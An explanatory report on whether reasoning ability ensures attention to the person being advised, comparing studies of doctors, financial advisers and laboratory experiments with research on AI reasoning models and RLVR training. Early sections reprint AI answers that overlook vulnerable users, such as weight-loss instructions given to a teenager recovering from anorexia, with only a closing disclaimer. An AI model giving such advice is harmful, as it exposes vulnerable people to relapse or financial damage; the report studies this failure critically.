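# Why reasoning ability does not ensure attention to the person being advised: evidence from human experts and AI reasoning models

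## What attention to the person being advised consists of

Good advice depends partly on general knowledge of the law, the medicine or the arithmetic. It depends also on the advisee, the person who receives it, and on that person's circumstances: facts such as income, illness, caring duties or access to services that change which advice is right. Research on doctors and other professionals has found that people can be very good at the general part and still neglect the particular part. AI developers now train language models to reason step by step, and millions of people bring those models questions about money and health. Does skill at reasoning bring attention to the advisee along with it? ("Attention" has its everyday sense here. In machine learning the word also names a component of neural networks, which is a different matter.)

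Suppose two tenants in England each ask which debt to pay off first. Both have £200 a month to spare, and both owe £2,000 on a credit card at 25% interest and £2,000 on a bank loan at 8%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *How to reduce your debt* explains one standard answer, which is to clear the debt with the highest interest rate first because it costs the most. That is sound advice for the first tenant. The second tenant is also £900 behind with the rent, and the landlord charges no interest on the arrears, so ranking the debts by interest rate puts the rent last. Each £200 paid towards the card saves this tenant about £50 a year but does not reduce the risk of eviction. *Priority debts and bills*, a guide from the British debt charity StepChange, puts rent, council tax and energy arrears ahead of credit cards because people who do not pay them can lose their home or their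 heating, or end up in court. Paying the card first could therefore lead to the second tenant losing their home, and an adviser could not tell from the question alone which tenant was asking.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much such differences matter. They based questions about health and money on Reddit posts, removed personal details, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another AI model graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a detailed profile. The generic grade was about 5 ("safe"), but the same answers got about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. A drop is believable, but its size is uncertain because some of it may come from the grading itself. The instructions for the second round let the grader take off a point for users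 with multiple constraints, and no human experts checked the grades.

### Four steps

An adviser who advises the second tenant correctly has noticed that circumstances could change the answer, asked about any that were missing, given each its proper weight, and changed the advice to fit. *On paper it was a surgical success* (Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same sequence to cases that 18 Dutch hospital specialists described in interviews. The doctor recognises a "red flag", probes it, decides whether it reveals something relevant, and builds that into the plan.

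An adviser first has to notice that they don't know something about the person, because otherwise they have no reason to ask. One of the Dutch specialists recalled a man in his seventies who survived an operation on his aorta and six weeks in intensive care, then spent at least six months in a psychiatric hospital. He had a past psychiatric admission and was already taking psychiatric drugs before the operation, but nobody had looked into either.

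An adviser can also notice a relevant circumstance without adapting the advice to it. Kempermann and colleagues reprint an AI answer that explains how to lose weight without a gym: eat at a calorie deficit, step on the scales once or twice a week, and measure your waist. It ends by telling anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional. The user profile was of a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer mentions the relevant circumstance only in a disclaimer, after instructions that could trigger a relapse.

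The second step, asking, is what researchers call elicitation. Its timing matters. In another of the reprinted cases, a delivery driver with two children, an income of $18,000 and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model lays out a seven-part plan, beginning with putting the whole sum in a savings account "while you think", and only afterwards invites the user to mention any high-interest debts. (The plan's second part does say to pay off expensive debt, so the harm depends on the driver stopping at the first.)

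Having users volunteer the facts seems to help only partly. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question, the gap between the two grades shrank from about two points to about one for the most vulnerable users. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the grader saw a profile of 14 items. The models may have made poor use of the details they had, or they may have needed others from the profile.

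Weighing is harder to observe, because an adviser can mention a fact without letting it influence the advice. This distinction is central to Ross and Lo's *One Size Fits None* (2026), which examines investment advice, where legal standards require a recommendation to reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, time horizon and need for ready cash together. Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for advice that should rest on many such facts but is driven by one or two. They test for it by measuring input sensitivity, which is how much the advice changes when a given fact about the client changes. The test works even where experts disagree about the correct portfolio, because no reasonable expert would base the portfolio on a single questionnaire answer.

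Giving a person's circumstances proper weight can mean reopening a settled question. A surgeon in the Dutch interviews described an older man with a broken elbow. A colleague had decided not to operate, with good reason, because the repair was complex and the man had other illnesses and a history of infections. Then the man arrived with a cane and said that his other hand did not work. The medical risks were the same, but the use of his injured arm now mattered more, so the surgeon went back over the decision with him.

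The last step, changing the advice, is the only one that reaches the advisee, and it can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* reports on 4,496 visits that patients recorded at US Veterans Affairs clinics. Clinicians probed 55% of the red flags across the whole study. Before clinicians received any feedback, their care plans addressed only 67% of the relevant circumstances that had come to light.

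*A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* reports that Weiner and colleagues divide clinical decision-making into two separate cognitive skills. One is classifying a condition and choosing its standard treatment, and the other is applying social, financial and functional facts to the individual. Researchers in this field use the term "contextual error" for a plan that fits the medical facts but fails because the doctor overlooked the patient's circumstances. If these skills are distinct, training doctors in the first does not ensure that they will have the second.

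### Circumstances and preferences

Preferences are what the advisee likes or values, including how they want things explained. In the debt case, they include which debt to clear first. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau describes a "snowball" method, which starts with the smallest debt. It may cost more in the long run than starting with the highest-rate debt, but it suits people who stay motivated by seeing quick progress. The choice between the two methods is largely a matter of temperament, but the rent arrears matter regardless of the tenant's temperament.

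Experienced professionals confuse a patient's context with the patient's preferences. When Modderkolk and colleagues asked the specialists in their study for examples of why context matters, 11 of the 45 examples showed preferences instead, such as a breast cancer patient who was fit for surgery but did not want to be resuscitated. The two are not always easy to separate, because context often explains preferences. A woman who refused disfiguring surgery for a tumour on her lip had worked in fashion, and felt that at over 80 she had already had a beautiful life.

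For AI the distinction matters because many benchmarks of "personalisation" test preferences alone. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, set out a sequence that looks almost identical to the four steps: the model should work out which attributes of the user are relevant, ask about them, weigh them and adapt. The attributes, though, are things like technical jargon, analogies and empathy. Each relevant attribute j gets a weight w_j, with the weights summing to 1, and a grade g_j of up to 5 for how well the response r matches the user's preferred value v_j. The score is the weighted sum:

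PrefAlign = Σ w_j · g_j(r, v_j)

The benchmark treats correctness as a separate requirement that depends on the problem and not on the user. The benchmark paper gives the example of a user who wants precise terminology while revising for an exam and plain language in a medical emergency. These preferences change how an answer should be explained, but not which answer is correct. In the debt case, the correct answer depends on the tenant, so a model could score perfectly on this measure and still tell the second tenant to pay the credit card company. The benchmark is still useful evidence on whether models ask questions at all.

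### What a reasoning model is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Its answer therefore depends on any intermediate steps it writes first, which are called its chain of thought.

Researchers first found that models did better at arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the steps written out. They later found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could help without any examples, as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, but developers then began to fine-tune models to produce such steps, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the user asks for one.

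Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its steps and a final answer, and the program compares the answer with the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Training then adjusts the model so that outputs which earn rewards become more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises, on average over the model's outputs, as

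r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is the problem, y is the output and r is the reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model π drifts from a reference model π_ref, and β sets how heavy the penalty is.

The reward usually depends only on the final answer, although a developer can also reward individual steps that a program can check, as *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) points out. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing in 2025 that rewarding only the final answer could draw out strong reasoning. The reward doesn't take into account the person who asked unless the developer includes that person in both the problem and the check.

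### Reasoning training is not general capability

Newer models tend to be larger and to have been trained on more text and given more reasoning training, and each of these changes can affect advice differently. For example, a model must have learned that tenants can be evicted to identify that rent arrears might matter, and it may have learned this from ordinary text long before any reasoning training.

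RLVR can have a narrow effect, as figures published by Lambert and colleagues show. In their model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the RLVR stage raised accuracy on school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%. The score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.7% to 68.2%, an average of safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%, and the overall average barely changed. This was an early, modest run on roughly 30,000 prompts, and the smaller changes may be noise. But *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects of reasoning-style training more generally, including poorer calibration, looser adherence to instructions and less abstention (declining to answer). The last could matter a good deal for advice, since a model that rarely declines to answer may also rarely stop to ask a question.

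### What "analogous" could mean

Suppose a doctor and an AI model both recommend a treatment that the patient cannot afford. Their failures could be similar in any of three senses, each of which takes more evidence to establish than the one before.

Human experts and AI reasoning models might both give advice that is sound in general but wrong for the person being advised. Counting bad recommendations from each group is enough to establish that.

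Human experts and AI models might also show the same pattern of errors, meaning they go wrong under the same conditions and at the same step. If doctors mostly fail to ask, while models mostly fail to use what the user has already told them, the two groups show the same behaviour but go wrong at different steps.

Human experts and AI models might also give the same bad advice for the same reason. One possible cause in humans is the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know. A model, however, could give the same bad advice because its training never rewarded asking questions. To show that the two share a cause, researchers would have to change the supposed cause in each and see whether both improve. This kind of similarity matters most in practice, because a remedy that works on doctors can be expected to work on models only if the cause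 is the same.

### Which comparisons test the claim

A single capable reasoning model that neglects its users is enough to show that reasoning ability does not *ensure* attention to them, but it leaves open whether reasoning helps a lot, a little or not at all. The direct test is to compare the same model with and without reasoning. An experimenter can switch the chain of thought on and off in a finished model, which isolates the effect of writing out the steps. This does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the training still affects the model when the chain of thought is off. To isolate that effect, a developer can compare a model just before and just after its reasoning training. Comparisons between a reasoning model and a different model are indirect evidence, since the two usually differ in size, data and much else.

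Even directly comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning is difficult, because the model may reason in both cases. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that models often reason in writing when asked for the answer alone. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained only 2.7 percentage points on competition mathematics from a chain-of-thought prompt. When the experimenters began the answer for the model and cut it off after at most 16 tokens, leaving no room to reason, the gain was 16.0 points. Of the 20 published comparisons they examined, 16 had done nothing to prevent this, and the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A study that finds little difference may therefore have compared reasoning with slightly less reasoning.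 This is harder to prevent when testing advice. A numerical answer can be cut off after a few words, but a useful answer to the second tenant takes several paragraphs, and the model can reason in those.

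## Doctors and financial advisers observed at work

Researchers can test whether doctors pay attention to a patient's circumstances by varying those circumstances, keeping the medical problem the same, and seeing whether the treatment changes. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), and his colleagues did this in a study published in 2010. Much of the later work on contextual error builds on that study.

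### Actors posing as patients

Between April 2007 and April 2009, actors made 399 visits to 111 internists (specialists in adult medicine) at 14 practices in the Chicago and Milwaukee areas. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which of their patients were actors.

The actors worked from four scripted cases. Every script contained two red flags, one medical and one contextual, and each case had several versions, which differed in what a doctor would learn by asking about the red flags. Weiner describes one case in UIC's 2010 podcast *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*. A patient whose asthma has got worse mentions that it has been tough since he lost his job. In the simplest version, a doctor who asks about the job learns that the patient is on his wife's insurance, and the right treatment is more asthma medication. In the contextual version, the doctor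 learns that he cannot afford his medication and takes it every other day. The medical news site MDedge adds that his wife's insurance does not cover drugs, and that he uses an expensive brand-name inhaler although cheaper generics exist. The doctor should switch him to a generic or refer him to a drug assistance programme. Prescribing a higher dose of the expensive inhaler would look correct in his medical record, but he would be even less able to afford it.

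A third version hid a medical complication behind the medical hint, and a fourth contained both complications. The doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. Their treatment plans were free of error in these shares of visits:

| Version of the case | Error-free plans |
|---|---|
| No complication | 73% |
| Medical complication | 38% |
| Contextual complication | 22% |
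| Both | 9% |

A doctor who ignored the remark about the job and prescribed more medication still got the simple version right, so the 73% doesn't mean that doctors were attentive. Only the contextual version separates doctors who noticed the remark from those who did not.

Failing to ask explains only part of the low score. Doctors usually had to ask to reach an error-free plan, but those who asked often still made errors. If about 51% asked and nearly all the error-free plans came from them, about 43% of those who asked (22 out of 51) produced one. The same calculation for medical complications gives 60% (38 out of 63). These figures are rough because the rates of asking cover all the versions together, but they suggest that doctors made less use of what they learned about a patient's life than of what they learned about the disease.

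The study used only four cases, and its designers built an opportunity for error into every visit. It therefore measures how prone doctors are to these errors, and the error rate in an ordinary clinic could be much lower.

### Real patients with hidden recorders

In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) followed real patients for up to nine months to find out whether contextual errors harmed them, which studies using actors cannot show. At two US Veterans Affairs clinics, 774 patients agreed to carry a concealed recorder into an appointment with one of 139 residents (doctors in specialist training), who had consented in advance. Coders looked for red flags such as missed appointments or poorly controlled diabetes, then scored how the doctor handled each one.

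If a patient with high blood pressure mentions losing a job, a doctor who says how sorry they are and moves on would score well on a widely used scale of patient-centred communication. The coders in this study gave credit only if the doctor also dealt with the consequence, such as pills that the patient could no longer afford.

The residents asked about 32% of the 548 red flags. They addressed 59% of the 208 circumstances that came to light, including some that patients had volunteered. Where the outcome was known, the original problem improved in 71% of cases if the plan had addressed the circumstance and in 46% if it had not. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of improvement were 3.7 times higher with such a plan, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 11.4. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, which covers a later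 and much larger Veterans Affairs programme, reports almost the same difference, 73% against 46%.

The 59% is not comparable with the much lower 22% in the actor study. The researchers who wrote the actors' scripts knew about every problem in advance, so they could count the ones doctors missed. Researchers working from a recording can't count a problem that the doctor never asks about and the patient never mentions.

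The link with outcomes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody assigned patients at random to doctors who adapted their plans. Patients whose circumstances were easier to fix might have been more likely both to receive an adapted plan and to improve anyway. Any fall in blood pressure, however small, also counted as improvement. All 17 blood pressure cases with a known outcome improved, including the five in which the doctor had ignored the circumstance.

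Most of this research comes from American primary care and internal medicine, but Modderkolk and colleagues interviewed 18 Dutch hospital specialists, who described 25 cases in which they had taken a patient's context into account and nine in which they had missed it. One surgeon was surprised when a fairly young man chose an operation and a permanent stoma over treatments that might have avoided both. The man explained that his 16-year-old son had died a few months earlier. He wanted no more check-ups or uncertainty, so that he could grieve.

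The 25 to 9 split cannot be read as a success rate, because doctors cannot recount circumstances they never discovered and those who volunteered were already interested in the subject. The kinds of cases they remembered may be more informative. The verbal cue they mentioned most often was a patient resisting treatment, and they gave no examples of context involving money, access to care or competing responsibilities. Doctors could easily miss the circumstances of the asthma patient in the actors' script, because he accepts whatever they prescribe and his problem is money.

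### Financial advisers and their clients' portfolios

The research on financial advisers covers far more people, though it has no scripted right answer. The main study is *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2017. It uses records on 581,044 clients and 5,920 advisers from three Canadian firms that sell mutual funds, for 1999 to 2012. The advisers had recorded each client's risk tolerance, time horizon, income, wealth and financial knowledge on a standard form, so the researchers could check how well those facts predicted the client's "risky share", the fraction of the portfolio in equities (company shares).

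They fitted this equation:

y_iat = μ_a + μ_t + θX_it + ε_iat

Here y_iat is the risky share of client i, who has adviser a, in year t. X_it is the client's traits, and θ is how much each trait counts. μ_t is the effect of anything that affected everyone that year, such as a fall in the stock market, and ε_iat is whatever remains unexplained. The important term is the adviser fixed effect, μ_a, which is how much more or less an adviser's clients hold in equities than their own traits would predict. If all advisers tailored portfolios to these traits in the same way, every μ_a would be about zero.

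Client traits alone explained 13.1% of the variation in the share of clients' portfolios held in equities. Adding adviser fixed effects raised that to 31.6%, so the adviser's identity added about 1.4 times as much as all the client traits together explained. Advisers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these effects would give similar clients portfolios whose equity shares differed by 20 percentage points. In the same model, a client's risk tolerance would have to rise from "low to moderate" to "high" to make that much difference.

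The advisers took clients' risk tolerance into account. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% in equities and the most risk-tolerant about 80%. But risk tolerance is closer to a preference than to a circumstance, and the advisers adjusted portfolios much less for circumstances. Equity holdings hardly varied with income and fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points as clients approached retirement, whereas a standard retirement fund cuts its equity share from 85% to 40% over the same years. Self-employed clients held slightly more in equities than other clients, although portfolio theory generally recommends less for people with unstable incomes.

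Cautious clients might choose cautious advisers, but this cannot account for most of the advisers' apparent influence. Foerster and colleagues studied clients who had to change advisers because theirs had retired, died or left the business. They included a fixed effect for each client to account for that person's lasting traits, including unrecorded ones. These client effects explained 31.3% of the variation in new investments, and adding adviser effects raised this to 47.5%.

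The low figure for client traits is weaker evidence of neglect than the adviser effects are. Foerster and colleagues note that similar traits explained 11.5% of the variation in risky share in a study of Swedish investors that used administrative data. Portfolios seem to fit people's recorded traits only loosely in general, so the Canadian advisers may have done little to improve the fit, but not made it worse.

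More than half of the advisers kept their own investments at the firm where they worked, so the researchers could compare advisers' portfolios with their clients'. An adviser who personally held 10 percentage points more in equities had clients who held about 2.5 points more, after allowing for the clients' traits. The adviser's own portfolio predicted clients' holdings better than anything else the researchers measured. Foerster and colleagues suggest that advisers project their own preferences and beliefs onto clients, which psychologists can test more directly in the laboratory. However, even with the adviser's own portfolio included, their model accounted for only 14.9% of the differences between advisers in risky share.

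### Time, pay, liability and training

In the actor study, Weiner found no relationship between the length of a visit and whether the doctor got the contextual cases right. This makes lack of time a less likely explanation for why professionals don't ask about people's lives, but it doesn't rule it out, since doctors who are running late may be distracted in visits of any length.

The effort needed to learn about a patient's life may matter more than the time available. In the 2015 interviews for *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information*, Veterans Affairs staff complained that facts about patients' lives were hard to find in long notes. One said that sorting through them to find out whether a man could care for himself "is exhausting. I just don't do it." The focus groups in *Factors impacting the delivery of contextualized care in serious illness* (2026)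 suggest something similar: the clinicians were motivated and had the basic communication skills, but their surroundings, teams and organisations got in the way.

Pay cannot explain much of the doctors' behaviour, because a doctor ordinarily earns no commission on an expensive inhaler. It could explain more of the advisers' behaviour, because their income comes largely from commissions on the funds they sell, and equity funds tend to pay higher commissions. Advisers aged 60 or over put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' portfolios into equities than the youngest advisers did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that this may be because of commissions, or because advisers near the end of their careers care less about their reputation. But commissions do not easily explain why clients' portfolios resemble the adviser's own, unless advisers come to believe in the products that earn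 them the most.

None of these studies measured the effect of liability. It could plausibly push doctors towards standard treatment, because treatment that follows a guideline is easy to defend. Weiner points out that most research on doctors' performance checks whether they follow rules. Among advisers, liability might encourage some tailoring. Portfolios followed clients' risk tolerance more closely than any other trait, and regulators can easily check it because it is recorded on the client's form. Advisers might equally have followed it because they thought it mattered most.

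Weiner favours training as the explanation. One of the Dutch specialists said that young doctors need so much energy to master the technical side of medicine that they have little left for the patient's surroundings. If so, doctors should pay more attention to patients' circumstances later, as they gain experience or are taught to do so.

### Whether more skilled advisers do worse

Neither the actor study nor the Canadian one shows that greater skill makes advisers less attentive. The doctors were all experienced, and the published results don't compare the better diagnosticians with the weaker ones. The financial advisers, on average, showed no ability to pick investments that beat the market, even before fees. The Canadian study is therefore evidence about professional advisers, but provides little evidence about people who reason exceptionally well.

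*Comparing announced with unannounced standardized patients for assessing diagnostic error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared the 111 internists with 59 final-year medical students who had seen the same actors in the same cases. The internists' odds of asking about the contextual hint were about two-thirds of the students' odds, and their odds of planning appropriate care were less than half. The students knew that they were seeing actors and the internists did not, so the gap may not mean that greater skill does harm. The internists also did worse at asking about the *medical* hint, which an expert's narrow focus on medicine would not easily explain. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the test was harder when it was unannounced.

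The 2010 results allow a rough check on whether the same doctors are good at both tasks. The share of error-free plans fell from 73% to 38% with a medical complication and to 22% with a contextual one, or to 52% and 30% of the starting rate. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 11% of plans should be error-free when a visit has both complications (73% × 0.52 × 0.30). If doctors who were good at one task tended to be good at the other, the figure should be higher. It was 9%, which is consistent with separate skills but is weak evidence for them. With 399 visits spread over four versions, a modest link in either direction would not show up, and two complications in one visit may also divide the doctor's attention.

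### Teaching, feedback and reminders

A lack of training does not seem to explain the problem, because the benefits of teaching did not carry over from actors to real patients. Schwartz, Weiner and Harris (2010), in *An educational intervention for contextualizing patient care*, found that medical students taught to ask about context produced better individualised plans for actors playing patients than untrained students did. Weiner's team then adapted the course into four one-hour seminars for a randomly chosen half of the residents in the 2013 study. Hidden recordings of those residents with real patients showed no benefit, according to Salehi, Schwartz and Weiner (2026), in *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs*.

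Salehi and colleagues call this a "skills-to-performance gap", meaning that doctors can do something when they know someone is assessing them but don't do it in routine work. This reading is reasonable, although the two tests also used different trainees. Knowing about a recorder doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap, since clinicians in the Veterans Affairs programme asked about red flags just as often when patients hid the recorder as when they revealed it. Exams with actors also differ from routine work in that students can assume the case contains something to find.

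Regular feedback on real visits has worked better. The Veterans Affairs programme gave 666 clinicians reports and case discussions based on their clinics' recordings. Their odds of asking about a red flag rose by about half, and the share of circumstances that their plans addressed rose from 67% to 72%. The hospitalisation rate among their patients fell from 19.0% to 16.5%. The programme's evaluators valued this drop at $25.2 million, and the programme cost about $337,000. That is a large return on a five-point improvement in plans, and emergency visits did not fall, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Salehi and colleagues gave trainee paediatricians a single round of feedback and found no detectable difference, but only 13 of the 51 recordings came after it. The trainees asked about only six of 50 red flags over the whole study.

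Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tried to spare clinicians the effort of finding the facts. Patients answered questions about difficulties in their lives before 452 visits to 39 clinicians in Chicago. In 177 of those visits, chosen at random, the computer system showed the clinician the answers at the start, together with warning signs from the medical record. Clinicians in these visits asked about 59% of warning signs, compared with 50% in the other visits, and addressed 58% of patients' circumstances in the care plan, compared with 50%. About four in ten circumstances therefore had no effect on the plan, even though the computer supplied much of the information.

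The patients who had this help did no better over the next six months. Their problems improved in 43% of cases, against 49% in the comparison group, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. Adapting care could still be useful, because the expected rise in the overall rate was too small for a trial of this size to detect. If an adapted plan raises the chance of improvement by 27 points, which is the Veterans Affairs figure taken at face value, then adapting another 8% of plans would raise the overall rate by only about two points.

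## Laboratory experiments on how experts misjudge other people

Studies of working professionals cannot easily separate the effects of skill from those of pay, workload and the kind of person who enters the profession. In a laboratory, psychologists can give some people knowledge that others lack, pay them for accuracy, and check how well they judge other people. But most participants are students or online volunteers, so an "expert" in these experiments may have had only a few minutes of practice.

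### Whether the best performers give the best advice

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, asked 100 people to play Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can in a grid of 16 letters. After six rounds, each player wrote advice for future players and rated how good it was. Another 2,085 people then played six rounds. Some of them, chosen at random, read one adviser's tips after the first round, and the rest read none, so the researchers could measure how much the tips improved scores.

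The advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. A similar study with darts had much the same result. The best players thought they had given the best advice, and readers who knew nothing about the writers agreed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study rated the advice on seven properties, such as how articulate and authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers found the advice. The best players made more suggestions, but more suggestions did not improve readers' scores.

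Levari and his co-authors offer several possible reasons. Skilled players may do the basics without thinking and so forget to mention them, they may be poor at explaining what they know, or they may give more tips than anyone can use. The experiments did not establish which is right. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that the study covered advice on *how* to do something, not *what* to do. A billionaire investor who cannot teach investing may still know which shares to buy. Advice about which debt to pay first is closer to advice on what to do.

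A bigger limitation for the question of attention is that the advisers wrote for strangers they would never meet, so they could not tailor their advice. The study is good evidence that performing well and helping others perform well are different skills, at least after six minutes of a word game, but it cannot show whether good performers overlook the person they are advising.

### What experts expect beginners to know

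Pamela Hinds came closer to that question in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999) by asking experts to predict how long beginners would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds found the same result when she varied people's expertise herself, so the explanation cannot just be that impatient people become experts. Techniques meant to correct the underestimates did not work well on the experts, and people with intermediate experience seemed to predict best.

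An expert could make this mistake because of knowledge, practice or forgetfulness. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, isolated the effect of knowledge. They popularized the phrase "curse of knowledge", which they credit to Robin Hogarth. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. They then gave other students the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in, and asked them to guess the first group's average prediction. The true earnings were no help with this task, so the best strategy was to ignore them.

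The informed students could not ignore it. Camerer and his co-authors describe their guesses with a simple model:

g = ω · x₁ + (1 − ω) · x₀

Here x₀ is the first group's average prediction, x₁ is the true figure, and g is an informed student's guess at x₀. The weight ω measures the curse, from 0 for someone who ignores the true figure to 1 for someone who assumes that everybody else knows it. If the first group predicted $3.40 on average and the true figure was $3.66, an informed student with an ω of 0.5 would guess $3.53.

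One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. To a reader who already knows the 1980 figure, that remark seems to show that earnings would rise, but a reader without that knowledge has much less reason to pick it out from the rest of the report.

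The students' guesses fell between the two extremes, although they earned a dollar for every guess within 10% of the right answer. Telling them the right answer after each company made no difference. Another 31 students did the same task without seeing the true earnings and showed no consistent error, so the extra knowledge probably caused the first group's error. Camerer and colleagues conclude that incentives do not reduce the bias, but they paid every student, so they could not compare results with and without payment. They showed only that the bias persists when people are paid.

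The bias was about half as large when groups of nine students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active. An adviser working alone with a client doesn't have a market to reduce the bias.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, measured how the bias changed as people learned. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated how many untrained students would know each one. Over three rounds, the students' own scores rose from 43% to 88%, while their average estimate for untrained students rose only from 53% to 57%. The true figure for untrained students was 44%. However, the students had already seen each answer once before they made their first estimate.

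In a second experiment, Tullis and Feder withheld the answers to a random half of the questions throughout. For those questions, students' estimates of how well others would do were about right on average in every round. For the rest, the estimates were roughly 6 percentage points too high at first and 10 points too high by the third round. But seeing the answers also helped students tell which questions others would find hard, since an obscure answer is a sign that a question is hard.

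### The displacement task

In 2007, the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the same bias in a task most adults would consider easy. They adapted a type of test normally given to young children, which measures theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels.

Participants read about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to a different container and then rearranges all four containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimate the probability that Vicki will look first in each container. Vicki doesn't know the violin was moved, so its actual location should not affect their estimates.

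Birch and Bloom told one group only that the violin was in another container, and told a second group that it was in the red one. Compared with the first group, the second gave the blue container a probability around ten percentage points lower and the red container one around ten points higher. A third group, told that the violin was in a container Vicki had no particular reason to try, did not show the same shift. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' judgments mainly when they can find a plausible reason for the distorted answer. Here, the reason was that Vicki might go to the place where she left the blue container.

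Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) later repeated the task in seven experiments and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size of the original one. Even in the original study, people on average thought that Vicki would probably look in the blue container. The task is evidence that adults' own knowledge can affect their judgments about someone else, but an effect this small would rarely change a piece of advice.

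### Starting from one's own view

Many psychologists explain these results by "anchoring and adjustment". People begin with their own view of a situation, which comes to mind automatically, and then correct it for differences between themselves and the other person. The correction takes effort, so they tend to stop too early. This produces an egocentric failure, in which they judge another person's situation from their own knowledge, tastes or position.

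Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested this account in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004). People took longer to decide that someone else saw things differently than to decide that someone saw things the same way, as expected if they start from their own view. Hurrying people made their judgments more egocentric, and paying them for accuracy made the judgments less so. People also tended to stop correcting once they reached an answer that seemed plausible, even if a further correction would have been better.

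The finding about payment is hard to reconcile with other studies. Tullis and Feder cite research in which rewards and penalties did not reduce the bias in accounting decisions, and other research in which explicit warnings about the bias had no effect. Perhaps effort helps only when people know which way to correct and by how much.

Tullis and Feder's own results support that explanation. In their last experiment, 352 students studied some trivia answers up to three times and others not at all, which made their own knowledge a poor guide to other people's. Half the students had to answer each question before estimating how many others would know it, which kept their own knowledge in mind. The other half estimated first and relied less on their own knowledge. Under the anchoring account, this should have improved their estimates, but they were no better at telling which questions other people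 would find hard. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the true difficulty, against 0.48 in the other group.

Tullis and Feder conclude that people misjudge others mainly because they lack good information about them, not because they rely too heavily on themselves. They limit this conclusion to telling hard questions from easy ones, and say they cannot tell from their data why people overestimate others' knowledge on average. The students in their experiments also knew exactly where their new knowledge had come from, whereas a doctor who learned something 20 years ago may find it much harder to remember that other people never learned it.

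### Imagining another person's view and asking about it

If people mainly lack information, thinking harder about the other person should not help much. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this in 25 experiments. The researchers told some participants to put themselves in another person's position before judging things like that person's emotions, honesty or preferences, and gave others no such instruction. The instruction made participants rely less on their own view. It did not make their judgments consistently more accurate, although most people expect it to help, and overall it may have made them slightly less accurate.

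In the final experiment, some participants could talk to the other person before making their judgments, and this improved their accuracy. Eyal and colleagues call this "getting" a perspective, as opposed to "taking" one. The improvement is not very surprising, since people who hear the answer should be better at giving it. The failure of perspective taking is more informative, because it held across many kinds of judgment and people did not expect it. *Through a looking glass darkly* adds that people trying to understand someone else seem largely unable to tell whether their method is working. An adviser who has imagined a client's life in detail may therefore feel no need to ask about it.

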